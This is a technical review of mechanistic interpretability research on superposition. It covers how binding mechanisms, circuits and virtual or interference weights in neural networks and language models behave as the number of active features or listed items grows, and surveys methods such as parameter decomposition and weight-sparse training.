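Neither design would work with a higher active count. Suppose the input contains two first names and two last names, and the network has to answer whether any of them match. The six lists form three pairs, and every athlete is on exactly one list of each pair. With four names present, each pair of neurons contributes at least 2, so the total is at least 6 and the network always answers "famous". The cancelling network fails less often, but it can still give a wrong answer. If four athletes have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first names of athletes 1 and 4 add up to +5 and the last names of athletes 2 and 3 add up to −5. The total is zero, so the network answers "famous" although no two names match.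 The cancelling trick therefore works for any number of stored names, but only when the input contains one full name at a time.

### From one active circuit to several active tokens

A design can have no error and still depend on few circuits being active at once. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) shows how one wide network can contain many small circuits if only one runs at a time. The network's width is divided into blocks, and each circuit uses a different pair. The signal passes back and forth between the two blocks from layer to layer, while a large negative bias keeps every other block at zero. The weights between two blocks belong to only one circuit, so ten blocks have room for about 100 circuits.

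Gibson notes that the construction doesn't directly extend to several active circuits. If one circuit moves its signal from block 1 to block 2 while another moves its signal from block 3 to block 4, both destination blocks have to stay open. The weights from block 1 to block 4, which belong to a third circuit, then wrongly carry the first circuit's signal into block 4.

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, studied a trained network whose input is a mixture of several active tokens (words or parts of words) from a large vocabulary, each with a random positive weight. The output should give all the tokens in the mixture the same probability and every other token almost none.

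A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. Each possible item has a few fixed positions in a row of switches, and adding an item turns on the switches at those positions. An item is judged to be in the set if all its switches are on. Every item that was added passes this check, but an absent item can also pass if other items have turned on all its switches.

In Gibson's account, the first-layer weights assign each token a set of positions, and the hidden layer evens out the inputs so that each position is either on or off. The output weights then lower a token's score for each of its positions that is off. The trained weights fit this description well, with the large positive weights into the hidden layer exactly matching the negative weights out of it, position by position. On most inputs, the tokens in the mixture got nearly equal probabilities. On rare inputs, a token outside the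 mixture got about the same probability as the correct ones, and other tokens had turned on all its positions, as in a Bloom filter's false positives.

Gibson also ran a simple load test on the frozen network, giving it more tokens at once than in training. The network still divided the probability evenly among them, which is better evidence about load than the other networks in this section provide. The account is incomplete because the weights Gibson analysed don't fully explain why the probabilities are so equal. Gibson says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

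In a Bloom filter, false reports depend more on how many switches are on than on how many items are active. Active items whose positions overlap turn on fewer switches, so they cause fewer false reports. Low overlap among all the codes is still useful, but on any single input it is better if the active codes overlap.

The same arithmetic applies to the network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, whose codes look much like a Bloom filter's positions. If all active values are positive and the codes are roughly random, an average of about 0.02 absent features will have every neuron in their code switched on at k = 2, about 1 at k = 5 and about 11 at k = 10. If half the active values are negative, as in training, the average at k = 10 is about 1, and inhibition should lower it further. The network also has to output each feature's strength, and its decoder may suppress some of these false positives.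 But if the code works as they describe, errors on absent features should become common somewhere between k = 2 and k = 10, in both the trained network and the rebuilt one.

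## Adding items to the prompt of a language model

Researchers can easily increase the load on a large language model by adding items to its prompt, whereas they can't rebuild the model from a formula or retrain it at every load. They start with a task that the model solves with two or three items and that already has a proposed mechanism. They then raise the item count n, keeping the task and wording the same, and check whether the mechanism still determines the output.

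Guessing is more accurate when the prompt contains fewer question-answer pairs. If a model can identify which answers are in the prompt but can't match them to questions, it will be right half the time with two pairs and 5% of the time with 20. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests recall of eight pairs with answers from a pool of 25 words, so it uses 1/8 rather than 1/25 as its baseline for guessing.

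### Binding and the positional mechanism

Most of these tests use binding, which means linking the things that belong together in a text so that the model can later use one to retrieve the other. After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model can reliably answer "Who loves pie?" only if it has linked pie to Ann. Each set of linked words is a group, and n is the number of groups.

With the positional mechanism, the model identifies the group containing "pie" as the second in the list, then retrieves the person from the second group. Feng and Steinhardt, and later Prakash and colleagues, found good evidence for this with two or three groups. Studies with seven groups also found a positional mechanism, but it predicted the models' answers poorly. Lists of two or three groups have at most one group that is neither first nor last, while a list of 20 has 18. A mechanism that works only for the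 first and last groups would therefore seem to explain almost all of a model's answers in a short list.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested longer lists and proposed two more mechanisms, the lexical and the reflexive. The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find its group and retrieve that word's partner.

The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. These models need it because they process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the model's activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". But the activations at "tea" can contain a pointer back to "Tim". The model picks up this pointer when it reads "tea" in the question and uses it to fetch the name.

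### Two prompts that separate the mechanisms

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with interchange interventions, in which they replaced an internal activation with the one from another input and observed which output followed. One pair of prompts looks like this:

| | First group | Second group | Third group | Fourth group | Question | Answer |
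|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale | Joe loves jam | Pete loves pie | Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Other | Joe loves ale | Ann loves pie | Pete loves jam | Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They ran the model on the other prompt and copied its residual stream at the last token. The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. They pasted this vector into the same place in a run on the original prompt and let the model finish. The model then had the original list but the other prompt's information about what to fetch:

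- If that information is "the second group", the model answers "jam".
- If it is "the partner of Ann", the model answers "ale".
- If it is a pointer to the word "pie", the model answers "pie".
- If the copied vector makes no difference, the model still answers "tea".

If the experimenters copy the vector at too late a layer, the model has already retrieved "pie", and copying the finished answer looks just like the reflexive mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an answer that did not appear in the original prompt, such as "cod". At the layer they had chosen, the model did not answer "cod", which is what we would expect if the vector contained a pointer to a word that wasn't there. When they copied the vector one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so it was able to name a word absent from the prompt.

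### From three groups to twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, and ran two of the smaller models on all ten of their tasks.

With 20 groups, the answer depended almost entirely on position when the copied vector pointed to the start or end of the list. When the vector pointed to the middle, position explained only about 20% of the answers. In many of the other cases, the model chose a group close to the one that position indicated. The rest mostly followed one of the other two mechanisms. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its group, the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last, and both contributed when it was in between.

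In the two models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested with every list length from 3 to 20 groups, position gradually lost influence over the middle groups as the list grew. All nine models showed the same overall pattern at 20 groups, although position had more influence in the larger Qwen models.

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each group i a score:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex (only if i = i_L) + w_ref (only if i = i_R)

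Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and the weights w set the strength of each mechanism. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise one group's score, but the positional mechanism also raises the scores of nearby groups. The curve's width, σ, is largest towards the middle of the list.

A wider curve makes position much less useful for distinguishing neighbouring groups. The correct group's positional score exceeds its neighbour's by 0.69 × w_pos when σ = 0.5, but by only about 0.007 × w_pos when σ = 3. Even a modest lexical or reflexive contribution can then determine which of the two groups scores higher.

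Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to interventions on Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups. The table shows how closely different versions of the formula matched the model's answer probabilities on the music task. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Mechanisms included | Answer first in group | Answer in between | Answer last in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
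| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Lexical only | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Reflexive only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| None: every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The exact positional mechanism, the account from short prompts, does worse than treating every group as equally likely, partly because the measure heavily penalises putting all the probability on one wrong group. Allowing for near misses raises the score considerably, so much of the old account's failure comes from treating position as exact. In Qwen2.5 7B, the bell curve alone scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on the same task.

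The 95% agreement that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report is the average of the first row. Each comparison uses probabilities averaged over 150 interventions, so the figure isn't the share of individual answers that the formula predicts correctly. The test cases also come from the same model and task as the data used to fit the formula. The formula leaves out some interactions. For example, the lexical signal was stronger when it pointed close to the positional one and weaker when it pointed close to the reflexive one.

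### Item count, text length and wording

A list of 20 groups also has more text than a list of three, so length alone might have blurred the positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by adding filler sentences to the shorter lists until they were as long as the list of 20. The padding changed the results little, so the decline came mainly from the number of groups.

They then placed up to 500 tokens of filler between consecutive groups to imitate open-ended text. Gemma 2 2B used much the same mixture of mechanisms even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional one gained some influence but became less precise. At about 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

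The filler consisted of sentences such as "this is a known fact", which contain nothing to keep track of. It is a good test of length, but a real 10,000-token document would also add many more people, objects and facts. A separate test varied only the wording, choosing at random from 12 phrasings for each group, and the results did not change.

### Recall of many pairs

*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many entity-task pairs models can recall from a prompt. Each prompt lists n entities, each with a task, and the model must then give the task of one entity. The pairs are in the prompt, not the weights, so the capacity limits of associative memories don't apply.

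For 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters, they estimated the number of pairs, n, at which recall falls halfway from its level at n = 1 to chance. This number grew roughly as the 0.82 power of the parameter count. The fitted curve gives about 11 pairs for a model with a billion parameters, but individual models varied a lot, and OPT-1.3B reached 38. In a coarser test of more models, the number stayed between 3 and 6 for Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

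These curves don't separate the effect of adding pairs from the effect of lengthening the text, which can be large. With only one pair, putting 256 unrelated tokens before the question lowered recall by a median of 14 percentage points, and by 54 points in one model. Ravulapalli and Chadha also show that we can't tell from a recall curve whether the model lost a pair or kept it but failed to retrieve it, because either explanation can fit any curve.

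They then looked at individual errors, which are more informative about superposition. If the model confuses entities because their activation vectors overlap, it should make more errors on entities with large overlaps. In seven models, the entity's position in the list predicted errors with a score between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlaps never improved this score by as much as 0.005. The model's wrong answer was the task of the entity with the largest overlap in 12% to 19% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

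This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that similar entity vectors get mixed up, but it doesn't rule out interference in general. The researchers measured each vector where the prompt introduces the entity, before its task appears, so the vectors couldn't yet contain the task. Garg and colleagues also showed with their construction that large overlaps between directions do little harm if the readout vectors avoid them.

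The wrong answers also did not come from neighbouring positions more often than chance, unlike the near misses in *Mixing Mechanisms*. Models recalled early pairs best, and recall did not improve again at the end of the list. The 256 tokens of filler before the question might explain why, but Ravulapalli and Chadha did not test this separately.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) suggests that superposition is why larger models are better at keeping old associations when new ones compete with them. But parameter count explained almost none of the variation in the opposite case, where old associations disrupt new ones. The evidence is behavioural, so superposition is one of several possible explanations.

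### A toy-model account that did not carry over

Binding studies derive mechanisms from short prompts. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, instead tested a mechanism derived from a toy model, using the N-back task from psychology. The model is given a sequence of 24 letters and labels each one by whether it matches the letter a fixed number of steps back. Models do worse as this distance grows, and they often output "match" when the same letter appeared one step nearer or farther back than the required distance.

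An earlier study of transformers with a single attention layer attributed the errors to imprecise attention. Under this explanation, attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, can't focus sharply enough on one letter. Gong tested this in 15 pretrained models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. When these models missed a real match, the most important heads were usually attending to the correct letter. They attended elsewhere on only 16%, 7% and 8% of the misses at distances of two, three and four.

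Gong then tried to fix each suspected problem and measured the change in sensitivity, which is zero for a model that can't tell matches from non-matches. Sharpening the heads' attention raised sensitivity by a median of 0.05. Halving the information about which letters stood at the other positions raised it by 0.60, and helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and distance. Removing an equally large but random part of the activations had no such effect. In Qwen2.5 14B at a distance of three, halving the information about the other letters raised sensitivity from 1.60 to 3.38.

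These interventions are strong evidence that other letters interfere with the decision even when the heads find the correct one. The earlier account applied to networks with one attention layer, but Gong found that adding a second layer was enough to remove the limit. The toy model was too simple to predict what would limit performance in a language model.

Gong varied the distance but kept every sequence at 24 letters, so the number of items didn't change. "Interference" also has a broader meaning here than in the toy models of superposition. Information about other letters could affect the decision because feature directions overlap or because several heads copy in the wrong letters, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these.

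### Circuits outside their original prompts

A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that researchers claim performs a task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one in GPT-2 small for sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The circuit finds the names, rules out the one that appears twice and outputs the other. The paper's sentence templates always have two people.

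In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added sentences such as "Mary was happy" to the prompt, so that both names appeared more than once. The three-step account then gives no correct answer, but when each name appeared twice, GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time. The table shows the strength of this preference as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names.

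| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the full model because of how researchers isolate a circuit. They replace the signals on all other connections with averages, and as a result the heads that detect repeated names missed the repetition of "Mary". The circuit correctly ruled out "John", but only because it was the one name those heads registered as repeated.

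When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found all 26 original components again, with 10 or 20 more connections. However, the original account of what those components compute did not hold on these prompts. They varied how often a name appears but kept the number of people at two.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on two-person prompts scored −0.62 on three-person prompts, where a circuit that matches the model would score 1. But the circuit scored only 0.07 on the prompts used to find it, so this result is very weak evidence about whether the mechanism transfers.

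*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) describes a circuit that completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. With everything else in the model disabled, the circuit recovered 89.5% of the model's performance on these prompts, 98.8% on sentences saying that something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on price ranges.

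On a list of increasing years, the circuit recovered only 67.8%, and adding a feed-forward layer and two attention heads raised this to 90.3%. This prompt had more numbers to track than the others, but its format was also different, so we can't attribute the drop to load. The other prompts varied only the wording or the subject.

Hanna and colleagues also found that when a prompt gave the end year first and asked for the start year, GPT-2 still used the same circuit and wrongly predicted a later year. A mechanism can therefore operate reliably on new prompts and still produce wrong answers.

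The choice of tool can change the explanation of how a model does a task, even when the prompts stay the same. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined the same task using a tool that approximates the feed-forward layers with sparse features. Some of the most influential features promoted large years almost regardless of the starting year, whereas the neurons that Hanna and colleagues described responded to the starting year. Researchers who compare a circuit at low and high load therefore need to use the same tool for both.

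### What the item count leaves out

Raising n doesn't necessarily raise the active count k at any one token. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes to read each character's main trait from the activations. At any point, the probes could read the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well, but they did worse on earlier characters, except for the first. So most of the added load was spread over different tokens.

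The probes could also read the previous character's trait, but the model used only its representation of the current character to answer questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?" It used the information about the previous character for other tasks, such as working out who came next. Counting the traits that a probe can read would therefore overstate how many compete when the model answers a particular question.

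A prompt with very few items can also create high load. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." To say what Bob prepares, a model probably has to link two people to the same word in different ways. The open-weight models performed close to chance and GPT-4o also struggled, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it. This task can be harder than retrieving an item from a much longer list, even though it involves only two people and two objects.

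Models may also avoid carrying all the items forward at once. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) finds that a model rereads a binding from its source when a question requires it. If so, a longer list adds more places to search but not necessarily more features at the final token. However, the control experiment behind this finding used only two entities, so the finding still needs testing with longer lists.

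A measurement that correctly identifies which mechanism determines the output can still miss other mechanisms that are present. In one version of their intervention, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to words missing from the original prompt. The model then relied on position alone, and its answers were scattered around the group whose position the copied vector indicated. The positional mechanism was still operating with 20 groups, but the other two usually outweighed it in the middle of the list.

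The 20% figure therefore applies when the mechanisms disagree, which they normally don't. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other mechanisms, the model consistently chose the word both mechanisms pointed to. So a model can stay accurate on long lists even though position contributes much less than it did on short ones.

Their main interventions also replaced the whole vector at the last token, which shows that the vector contains all three signals but not whether they use separate directions or overlap. To connect the results to superposition, researchers would need to count the active features at that token as n rises and measure how much those features interfere with each other.

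## Reading mechanisms from weights when features share them

Interventions show how a model handles the prompts that researchers try. The weights are the same for every prompt, so a mechanism read from them would also predict what the model does at untested loads. Adler and colleagues reconstructed logical formulas from networks' weights, but those networks had roughly as many neurons as clauses. When many features share the same dimensions, the weights also contain connections that serve no purpose.

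### Two overlapping directions

If each feature has its own neuron, a weight is easy to interpret. The weight from the "French" neuron to a later unit is the effect of French text on that unit, and a weight of zero means there is no direct effect.

If features share neurons, no single weight belongs to one feature. To find a feature's effect on a later unit, we multiply the feature's direction by the unit's incoming weights and add up the results. Researchers call this sum a virtual weight because the network doesn't store it.

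Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents French text along (1, 0) and dogs along (0.6, 0.8). A later unit should respond only to French, so it has input weights (1, 0), a bias of −0.7 and a ReLU. Its virtual weight from French is 1, and its virtual weight from dogs is 0.6, even though dogs are irrelevant to its task.

With only two features, weights of (1, −0.75) would avoid this, because they give dogs 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But if the layer also represents music along (0.6, −0.8), no weights of the form (1, s) can remove the connections from both dogs and music. They give dogs 0.6 + 0.8s and music 0.6 − 0.8s, which always add up to 1.2. Removing the connection from dogs raises the one from music to 1.2, more than the connection from French.

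With the original weights (1, 0), dogs or music alone contributes 0.6, which the bias removes, so the accidental connections have no effect when only one feature is active. When dogs and music are both active, the unit outputs 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, more than the 0.3 it outputs for French. We can't judge from a virtual weight's size alone whether it matters, because that depends on which features occur together.

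Feature load matters much more for reading weights than for running the network. Adding features that are inactive on a given input barely changes the interference on that input, but each feature's accidental connections increase in proportion to the total number of features. With 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, each feature has about 16 accidental connections with magnitude above 0.1, so a useful connection of 0.1 would be hard to find.

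### Interference weights in toy models

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these accidental connections interference weights. It studies them in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which it treats as a compressed circuit that should connect each feature only to its own output. The table of overlaps between features is then a table of virtual weights whose correct values are known.

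Interference weights can be defined in two ways. The first defines them as the difference between the actual virtual weights and the ideal ones. Under the second, a virtual weight is useful if deleting it alone raises the loss, and it is interference if the loss falls or stays the same. The second definition doesn't require knowing the ideal circuit, so researchers can also apply it to real models.

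In a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions and an average of two features active at once, the useful weights were mostly the large ones. When Olah and colleagues retrained the model with another random seed, the useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights were unrelated.

Real models are harder to read because useful and accidental weights overlap in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced the one-to-one circuit with random connections among 128 features in 16 dimensions. Each feature was active with probability 0.3, so about 38 were active at once. Ignoring small weights no longer worked because it would also remove useful ones. However, they couldn't find a setting in which this overlap lasted until training converged.

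Another experiment used two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets were never active together. The virtual weights between the sets varied more widely than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. This makes sense, since overlap between features that are never active together doesn't hurt the network's performance. But it means that some of the largest virtual weights may connect such features.

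The same problem affects the features that researchers extract from language models with sparse autoencoders and similar methods. Even if every extracted direction is correct, the virtual weights between them include interference. Olah and colleagues work with tens of millions of features, and ten million features have 10¹⁴ ordered pairs, too many to delete one at a time. They tried scores that take less compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has an effect. These scores were better at keeping the most important weights than at finding all the useful ones.

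Researchers can avoid much of the problem by tracing only the connections that are active on one prompt, but the resulting explanation covers only that prompt and the load it creates. Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a model across all prompts, though they present their note as preliminary and express low confidence in its claims.

### An interference weight in a trained language model

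In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They replaced its feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer using sparsely active features. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. There were about 331 million, more than 100 times the original model's parameter count.

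The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. A researcher who read only the largest weights would conclude that the model had learned to predict "utions" after "IN".

The largest weights into a feature for newlines came from positions in the text, but a second path, through attention, carried nearly opposite position signals. The two added up to a roughly constant value, so the large weights wrongly suggested that the feature tracked position.

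Turner and colleagues ranked the virtual weights by how much each changes the model's output probabilities. Deleting the bottom 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), and deleting 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Almost all of the most influential weights were useful, but those with moderate influence were a mix of useful and harmful.

Even with interference removed, the model was still complex. In a random sample of virtual weights, 48% reduced the loss on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would require about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different set of features would give a sparser description, but they haven't found such a set.

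### Splitting weights into parts that few inputs use

Instead of finding features first and then reading the connections between them, researchers can split the weights themselves. The attribution-based parameter decomposition of Braun and colleagues treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and looks for components that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Many sets of components satisfy this equation, so the training objective has three terms:

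- **Faithfulness** penalises the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality** uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes on an input, keeps only the top few, and penalises any change in the output.
- **Simplicity** penalises the singular values of each active component's matrices, which favours components that use few directions and few layers.

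On the pentagon, the method found the five correct components, one for each feature's column of weights, but made them about 10% too short. It also worked only for a narrow range of settings, and each component took as much memory as the whole network.

The most awkward setting was the number of components to keep on each input. This is essentially the active count, so a researcher has to guess the load before looking for the mechanisms.

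*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* removes this setting. It splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A matrix can have more pieces than dimensions, which superposition may require. For each piece c, a small network predicts an importance g_c between 0 and 1 on the current input. Training then uses the matrix

W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with m_c drawn at random between g_c and 1.

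Here v_c is the direction the piece reads and u_c is the direction it writes. A piece with importance 1 always stays intact, and a piece with importance 0 may be left alone, weakened or removed. The objective penalises high importances, any difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces, and changes in the output under these random masks.

Random masks are a stricter test than deleting all the pieces judged unimportant together. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions, as the position signals in the newline example did, deleting both may change nothing. A random mask can delete just one of them, which would reveal that the network uses both.

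The table shows how closely the pieces matched the true columns in the toy models. A direction match of 1 means a piece points the same way as its true column, and a length ratio of 1 means the two are equally long.

| Toy model | Direction match | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an added identity matrix | 1.000 | 0.992 |
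| 40 in 10, with an added identity matrix | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the compressed computation network, the stochastic method split the input weights into 100 pieces, one per feature. It split the output weights into 50 pieces, but nearly all inputs used these together, so they effectively formed one component. The older method had wrongly split the output weights into 100 components, one per feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes this error to a poor choice of how many components to keep. A wrong guess about load therefore caused the older method to produce a wrong mechanism, even in a network with 50 neurons.

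These successes show little about cases where many features are active at once. The experimenters activated one feature at a time to check which pieces the compressed computation network used. The clean split also didn't reveal that the network's good score depended on an unintended term in its labels. The stochastic method is still sensitive to its penalty on importance, and gives a wrong decomposition if that penalty is too weak or too strong.

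### Parameter decomposition in language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on a large public text collection. Their main changes to the method were to add a search for the masks that damage the output most and a penalty on pieces that many inputs use.

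The decomposition split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were active on each token. The last column of the next table shows how much of its original training the model had needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
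| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces therefore add up to almost the whole model, but keeping only those that the method marks as important on an input loses a meaningful part of the model's performance. Deliberately harmful masks did more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the masked model's output probabilities were from the original's using KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical. It was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps.

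The load in this test was realistic in that the model processed ordinary text and nobody chose how many features were active. But 205 active pieces across 24 matrices is only about nine per matrix. The average matrix had about 415 pieces in use, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the model's residual stream. In the toy models, the method separated more mechanisms than there were dimensions. These averages don't show that it did so here, though some matrices may have had more pieces than dimensions.

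Olah and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the weights of separate mechanisms may not add up to the network's weights. Suppose two features share one dimension in opposite directions and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but two separate components would each need a weight of 2, for a total of 4. The decomposition therefore has to treat the two operations as one component. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of something similar in their language model, where some components seemed to serve two unrelated purposes, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

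Their pieces preserved more of the model's performance than transcoders with a similar number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective. They also edited some weights by hand to test their understanding, and this changed how the model predicts emotions in the way they intended, which they call a proof of concept.

The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter was unsure whether the method could yet separate two frequently active circuits under realistic conditions, though in theory it should. This case matters most at high active counts, and the published averages don't test it.

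### Training networks with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of reading shared weights by training models whose features share fewer weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a feature over many neurons.

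They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall language-modelling loss.

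The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Two neurons detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. However, some of the nodes they examined also responded to unrelated things in ordinary code.

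Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Making a model of fixed size sparser reduced its capability. Larger models improved the trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely to match the most capable dense models.

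One of the circuits could be tested directly under a harder load. It closes a list with one bracket or two depending on the average of an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens. In a simplified version, one open bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. Among 20 tokens, two open brackets also give 0.1, so the circuit wrongly closes the nested list with one bracket.

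The complete sparse model made this mistake on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is good evidence that the circuit explains the sparse model, because the circuit predicted a failure outside the examples used to find it. The evidence about dense models is weaker, since they could make the same mistake for another reason. The test also varied the length of the text, not the number of features that share a dimension.

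Gao and colleagues connect the two kinds of model more directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. A bridge before every attention and feed-forward layer translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translations. It also rewards hybrids, which switch between the models partway through, for producing outputs close to the dense model's.

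If the hybrids work well, any difference between the two models' methods must be within a single layer. But methods can still differ substantially within one layer. The two handmade networks for recognising athletes' names, for example, give the same answers in different ways. Gao and colleagues describe their bridge results as preliminary. Bridges offer a way to test whether sparse circuits carry over to dense models, but the results so far don't show that these circuits generally do.

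Small circuits can also misrepresent the sparse model itself. Turner and colleagues report that Drori repeated the sparse training and found circuits that were small and readable but unfaithful to the model's computation. Gao and colleagues guard against this by checking that deleting a circuit's nodes badly harms the model's performance on the task. This check shows that the nodes are necessary, but not that the circuit works the same way when the rest of the model is active.

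In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights without choosing a task first. They deleted a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then kept the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this restores most of the lost performance, and keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply restores little. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

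| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 37% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12% | 0.4% |

If the test had not used new text, the dense models would have looked much more readable than they are. Drori's two models have the same architecture, so the gap between them is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret. But even in the most readable model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the test, and a passing rule describes when a weight matters, not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply the test to frontier models once researchers have found better units than single weights, possibly through parameter decomposition.

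## Measuring load and interference in released language models

An experimenter who raises the number of active features from 2 to 20 needs to know how close 20 is to a realistic load. Most estimates of this load in language models come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

### Estimating the number of features and the active count

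A sparse autoencoder gives each feature in its dictionary a value, which is zero for most features on any one token. It then multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds the results. This sum has the same form as the activation in the toy models, so we can estimate F by the size of the dictionary and k by the number of nonzero values on a token.

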